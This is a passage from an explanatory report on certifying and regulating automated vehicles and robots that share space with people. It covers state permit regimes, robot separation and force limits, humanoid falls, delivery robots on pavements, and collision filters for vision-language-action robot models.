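States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) sorts most of the jurisdictions it reviews into three groups, as of January 2026.

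| Approach | Examples | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic legal compliance | Georgia, North Carolina | Registration, insurance and compliance with existing laws |
| Self-certification to the state | Arizona, Washington | The same, plus a plan for dealing with police, a declaration to the state and regular reports |
| Permit | California, Pennsylvania, Texas, District of Columbia | The same, plus official permission before operating |

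Pedestrians' protection against an untested autonomous system depends partly on where they are, because permit requirements differ. California has separate permits for different stages of testing and deployment, and a company that carries passengers needs permission from two agencies. Texas has required authorisation since September 2025, but its conditions are much briefer. The District of Columbia still requires a human safety driver.

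The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, could replace much of this patchwork by expanding NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and setting a clearer federal framework. In their November paper, Ahsan and colleagues still describe the United States as having no unified federal framework. NHTSA is also preparing new voluntary guidance on subjects such as safety cases and behaviour after a crash, and is taking comments until July 2027.

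Copying the UN rules into US law would be difficult. Sidley points out that federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, whereas under the UN rules an authority judges a safety argument. A test with a child dummy fits the US approach well, but it is much harder to write a pass-or-fail test for the claim that a car slows wherever a child might be hidden.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines approval before launch with supervision afterwards. A company has to take legal responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives, and vehicles that need no human in charge also need a licensed operator. The Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. It also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame, and makes it an offence to withhold or falsify important safety information. Such a law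 would have given Cruise a strong reason to tell regulators explicitly about the dragging. In July 2026, Gardner wrote that the government still had to develop the detailed regulations needed to implement the Act.

China also requires approval before launch. Under a national pilot programme that began in 2023, manufacturers of Level 3 and 4 vehicles apply for approval and operate in designated areas, while robotaxi companies need permission from local authorities. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said the country's rule for automated driving would build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The added detail could make the rule easier to enforce but harder to keep up to date.

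### What an audit can establish

An auditor can check whether the evidence in a safety case exists and supports the claims. For the branch about pedestrians emerging from cover, the auditor could read the timing records, repeat some of the tests with dummies and look for situations the developer left out. Audits are especially useful for checking independence, because design documents and wiring diagrams should show whether the planner and supervisor share a sensor, a power supply or a list of detected objects before a crash occurs.

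An audit is much weaker evidence about rare failures. If an auditor watches 50 test runs with a dummy and the car stops every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. An audit also applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. An auditor who tested Waymo's cars around school buses in August 2025, a month before the faulty update, might well have approved them.

Only putting the cars into operation shows how often people step out late, how they respond to the cars, and which dangers nobody thought to list. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, similarly calls operational experience the true test. Regulators are also interested in near misses and other early warnings, because waiting for injuries would be a poor way to learn.

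A European Commission paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs tested such warning measures on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the road user ahead identified the crash in about 88% of cases, and the time to collision in about 83%. Measures like these could help show whether a fleet is getting safer, but they would also flag many harmless moments because normal driving is far more common than crashes.

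Near-miss reports depend on what the car detects. If a car narrowly misses a cyclist whom its software never detected, its records may not show a near miss. To find such cases, regulators need evidence from outside the company, such as police and hospital records or footage from cameras like the ones on Austin's school buses.

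## Robots that share space with people

Traffic law mostly keeps cars and people apart. A robot arm in a factory, a humanoid in a warehouse or a delivery robot on a pavement is slower than a car, but it may work within reach of people, and some jobs require the robot to touch people.

### Keeping a distance or limiting the force

IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, describes two classic ways to protect people near industrial robots. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but too gently to injure them.

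The separation distance works like a car's stopping distance, except that the person is also walking towards the machine:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + ½ × robot's speed × stopping time

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving towards them at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. The person covers 0.64 metres in that time. The robot covers 0.10 metres before it starts to brake and 0.15 metres while braking, so the gap between them shrinks by 0.89 metres. Engineers then add allowances for sensing errors and for how far a person can reach. An outstretched arm can add about 0.85 metres.

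The distance shrinks as the robot slows, so the robot can keep working at reduced speed while someone approaches. These figures assume a constant reaction time and braking rate.

| Robot's speed | Time to stop after reacting | Distance before allowances |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 0.6 s | 1.92 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.89 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.49 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.31 m |

Force limits depend on whether the person can move away. IBF Solutions distinguishes a hand clamped against something by the robot from an upper arm that is only pushed aside. The standard for industrial robots also limits pressure, which matters most for sharp edges. A force of 140 newtons is a firm push when spread over 10 square centimetres, but the pressure is 20 times as high when the same force acts through a corner of half a square centimetre.

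The pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and increased the pressure until each person said it had begun to hurt. The limits therefore mark the start of pain, which normally comes well before injury. The volunteers did not include children or frail older people, so the limits are a poor guide for them.

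A force limit also implies a speed limit. If the body part behaves like a spring of stiffness k, then

highest contact speed = force limit / √(k × m)

where m combines the two moving masses (their product divided by their sum). Take a limit of 280 newtons for a brief push on the chest, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a torso of 40 kg. A robot arm with a moving mass of 20 kg could then touch the person at up to 0.49 m/s, and one of 5 kg at up to 0.84 m/s. This is why robots that rely on force limits tend to be light and slow.

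### Stopping a robot that can fall

A robot arm bolted to the floor has brakes that hold it still when the power goes off, so cutting the power usually ends the danger. But if the arm has already pinned someone, the brakes keep them pinned, which is one reason the limits for clamping are stricter.

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. ISO's draft standard for such machines, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, says they "could become unstable in the absence of power". If a rigid pole 1.75 metres tall topples from upright, its tip hits the ground at about 7 m/s (16 mph). The pole can hit anyone within 1.75 metres, nearly twice the separation distance in the worked example. A robot whose knees fold would still fall, though differently.

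Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that the company once connected its humanoid robot, Digit, to a safety controller outside the robot, and that Digit fell when communication failed. Agility later put the controller on board and added a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that in this kind of stop, the motors keep their power while the robot slows down and lose it only afterwards. Even with these changes, Agility kept the robots at its customers' sites behind physical barriers.

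In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. When the robot detects someone, it can move out of the way, stop or sit down, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). Sitting is a sensible backup because a seated robot has less far to fall, but it takes time. If the robot needed 0.1 seconds to react and 1.5 seconds to sit, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover about 2.6 metres before the robot was seated. Sitting also requires power and working joints throughout, so a failed battery or knee motor could remove the backup just when it is needed.

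Digit 5 detects people with AI software, so none of these responses protects a person the software misses. Agility says developers should measure how often such models fail and keep monitoring them in use, but its account gives no figures. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the company's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. Earlier models had to stay behind barriers, so those hours are evidence of reliability but little evidence of how safely Digit works beside people. The article also notes that legged humanoids remain a bigger risk near people than similar wheeled robots.

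### Which standard covers which robot

The main international standards divide robots by where they work, which leaves awkward gaps for machines that move between workplaces and public areas.

| Standard | Robots it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Revised editions published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal or commercial use | 2014 edition, with a final draft of its replacement awaiting approval in June 2026 |
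| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must actively balance | Committee draft under review in June 2026 |

According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 includes the requirements for robots that work alongside people, which were previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066. But ISO (2025) excludes places open to the public from Part 2, so a company that takes an industrial robot into a shop can't rely on that standard to show that customers are safe. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* covers physical contact between people and robots, but not industrial or medical uses.

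Existing standards don't fully cover humanoid robots in factories. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance themselves, according to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1. The new standard should close that gap, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so companies may be selling these robots for years before the standard is ready.

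According to The Robot Report, an IEEE study group concluded that the field still needs measures of stability, ways to test them and standards for how a robot should respond to a fall. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and fewer on standards, which lag behind the technology.

China may set standards faster. Its industry ministry has proposed formulating at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that on 2 December 2026 the ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards, including one for mechanical safety and another that would require a robot to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. The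 consultation is about whether to develop these standards, so manufacturers don't yet have limits to design to.

### Delivery robots on the pavement

Pavement robots vary widely in size and speed. Starship's robots weigh about 35 kg and travel at up to 4 mph, a brisk walking pace. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows robots of up to 550 pounds (250 kg) without their load, at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas. A robot at the Pennsylvania limits carries over 60 times as much kinetic energy as a Starship robot at full speed. If both have a latency of 0.3 seconds and brake at 3 m/s², the heavier robot needs 6.4 metres to stop, compared with 1.1 metres for the Starship robot.

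Even a small, slow robot can hurt a cyclist, because most of the speed in the collision is the cyclist's own. The cyclist in the earlier example, riding at 13 mph, needed 12 metres to stop. If a robot rolls into the cycle lane 5 metres ahead, that cyclist has to swerve or hit it.

People who use wheelchairs and mobility scooters have less room to get around a robot. In West Hollywood in 2025, a Serve Robotics robot cut in front of a man on a mobility scooter and the two collided. In Pittsburgh in 2019, a wheelchair user crossing a road reported that a Starship robot was blocking the kerb ramp she needed when the lights changed. The University of Pittsburgh paused the robots' trial. A collision filter would have classified that robot as safe because it was standing still.

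It would help to have the robot wait well back from the ramp and start crossing only when the ramp on the far side is clear. Stopping at one edge of the ramp isn't enough. On a ramp 1.2 metres wide, for example, a robot that takes up 0.6 metres leaves a gap too narrow for most wheelchairs.

Several delivery robots together can block a whole pavement. Coco's robots did so in Chicago in September 2026, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). McClure's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* (2026), published that month, describes delivery robots' failure to follow the rules of the road and pavement as a common problem.

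City rules matter because international standards leave much unspecified. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft of the new service-robot standard, sets no requirements for robots in road traffic, although delivery robots have to cross roads. San Francisco's 2017 ordinance limited test robots to 3 mph and allowed only nine in the city. Toronto banned robots from pavements in 2021, while Chicago allowed them under a pilot programme.

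Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that some US cities were also exploring whether operators should share data or help pay for better pavements. The data could do more for safety than the money because, as with robotaxis, a city can't calculate an incident rate without mileage.

### Filters for robots that follow instructions

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the banana" into movements. Like end-to-end driving models, these models don't necessarily produce a list of obstacles, so the safety filter has to build its own.

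*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a vision-language model, which can interpret pictures and text together. The model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the one object most likely to get in the robot's way, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds that object, depth cameras measure its shape, and the software encloses it in the smallest ellipsoid that fits. A second ellipsoid represents the robot's gripper, and a control barrier function keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

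In simulation, the robot attempted 16 tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, with household objects placed in the way. Without the filter, it avoided every collision in 17% of 1,600 runs and completed the task in 58%. With the filter, it avoided every collision in 69% and completed the task in 68%. Completion improved partly because the robot no longer knocked obstacles over in front of the objects it had to pick up. On the longest tasks, however, completion fell from 54% to 46%.

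Almost a third of the filtered runs still included a collision. Hu and colleagues mainly blame perception, since the software sometimes chose the wrong obstacle, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. The filter also covered only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could hit things. In other runs the filter prevented a collision but pushed the arm into positions that were rare in its training, such as unusually high ones, and the robot never resumed the task.

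#### Protecting the whole arm

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, extend the protection to the whole arm and anything it is holding. Their software divides the workspace into small cubes, marks the occupied ones, and calculates a safety value h throughout the free space by solving Poisson's equation:

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, where f is negative and h = 0 on every obstacle's surface

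In two dimensions, the solution would look like a rubber sheet pinned down at the obstacles and pushed up everywhere else. Its value is positive in free space and falls smoothly to zero at each obstacle's surface, so it can serve as a barrier function for obstacles of any shape. The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object.

Finer detail takes longer to calculate. With 1-centimetre cubes across a workspace 2.4 metres wide, each update took 262 milliseconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 42 centimetres. The researchers therefore used 3-centimetre cubes for most of the space and 1-centimetre cubes only around the task. This cut the update to 8.5 milliseconds, during which the same person covers about 1.4 centimetres.

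They then compared both filters on the same simulated tasks. They gave Hu and colleagues' filter the correct obstacle instead of running the vision-language model to identify it, so the model's errors could not affect the filter's results. They also changed how they counted collisions and successes, so the figures differ from those above.

| Method | Task completed | No collision | Completed with no collision |
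|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49% | 23% | 18% |
| Hu and colleagues' gripper filter | 68% | 73% | 54% |
| Whole-arm filter that ignores the held object | 52% | 77% | 38% |
| Whole-arm filter that includes the held object | 56% | 91% | 52% |

The full version cut the share of runs with a collision from 27% to 9%, but it completed no more tasks safely than the gripper filter did. Often the model kept reaching for an object the filter blocked it from touching. On tasks that varied the target object, completion fell from 50% without a filter to 39% with the full version, although collision-free completion rose from 21% to 38%. A failed task is better for someone standing nearby than a collision, but an owner whose robot fails at its tasks may switch the filter off, as the F-16 pilots might have done.

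Some of the remaining collisions involved obstacles the sensors never detected or objects that slipped in the gripper. Others came from how the simulator handles contact.

Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real robot arm. The model proposed movements 10 times a second, the obstacle map updated 40 times a second and the filter corrected commands 150 times a second. The arm put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and the safety value stayed positive. The demonstration is useful but too small to give a failure rate. The researchers acknowledge that an obstacle can move too fast for the map to keep up or for the arm to dodge.

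A robot has to touch whatever it picks up, so the software erases the area around the target object from the obstacle map. This creates another, less obvious weakness, because the software could also erase someone's fingers from the map if they are already holding the object.

#### Training the model to be safer

Developers can also train the model itself to avoid danger. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains a second network to judge whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state, much as reachability analysis does. Training rewards progress on the task while the robot can still avoid unsafe states, and concentrates on recovery when it is near one. A vision-language model supplies the safety scores by grading images against a rubric, so people don't have to label every step.

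Across five sets of navigation and handling tasks, this method reduced the accumulated safety cost by an average of 57% and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points compared with SafeVLA, an earlier safety-trained model. Because the safety cost is a score, the reduction can't be converted directly into a number of collisions. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains the robot on predicted video of what its actions would lead to, so it can learn from predicted accidents rather than real ones.

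Neither kind of training provides the guarantee that a barrier function can. But a scorer that interprets images and text can penalise harms unrelated to distance.

### Handing over something hot

Suppose a person asks a robot for tea, and the robot holds out a mug of nearly boiling tea. Separation monitoring would prevent the handover even if the tea were cold. Force limiting would allow it because the robot's touch is gentle, and a geometric filter would allow it once the software had marked the person's hand as the place to deliver the mug. None of these methods distinguishes hot tea from cold, because the positions, speeds and forces are the same.

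Handing someone a knife blade first raises the same problem. The filter can keep the knife away from everything marked as an obstacle, but nothing in it makes the robot offer the handle first. An ordinary camera can't measure the tea's temperature, so the robot needs a thermal sensor or has to infer the danger from clues such as steam or a kettle that has just boiled.

A vision-language model can make that inference, but perhaps not quickly enough to control the arm. A filter that runs 150 times a second has 6.7 milliseconds for each command. If the model takes one second to answer, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels half a metre in the meantime, and the person may have moved too. The model can also be wrong, as it was when it misidentified obstacles for Hu and colleagues.

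The delay matters less if the robot queries the slow model early. Tea stays hot for minutes, so the robot can check before it picks up the mug, and a fixed arm can wait safely. The slow model can then set limits for a fast filter to enforce, such as keeping the mug level and setting it down on the table instead of in someone's hand. Brunke and colleagues built a filter of this kind, which *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes as applying barrier functions to semantic constraints, meaning limits that depend on what objects are. For example, a filter could stop a robot from moving a cup of water over a laptop. Waymo likewise uses a separate part of its driving model to interpret unusual sights.

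This division of work fails when the meaning of a scene changes quickly. A child may reach for the mug while the robot is passing it to an adult. The fast filter allows a hand to take the mug, and the slow model has not yet identified the hand as the child's. Stopping would leave hot tea within the child's reach, and jerking the arm away could spill it. A lid on the mug would protect the child in either case.
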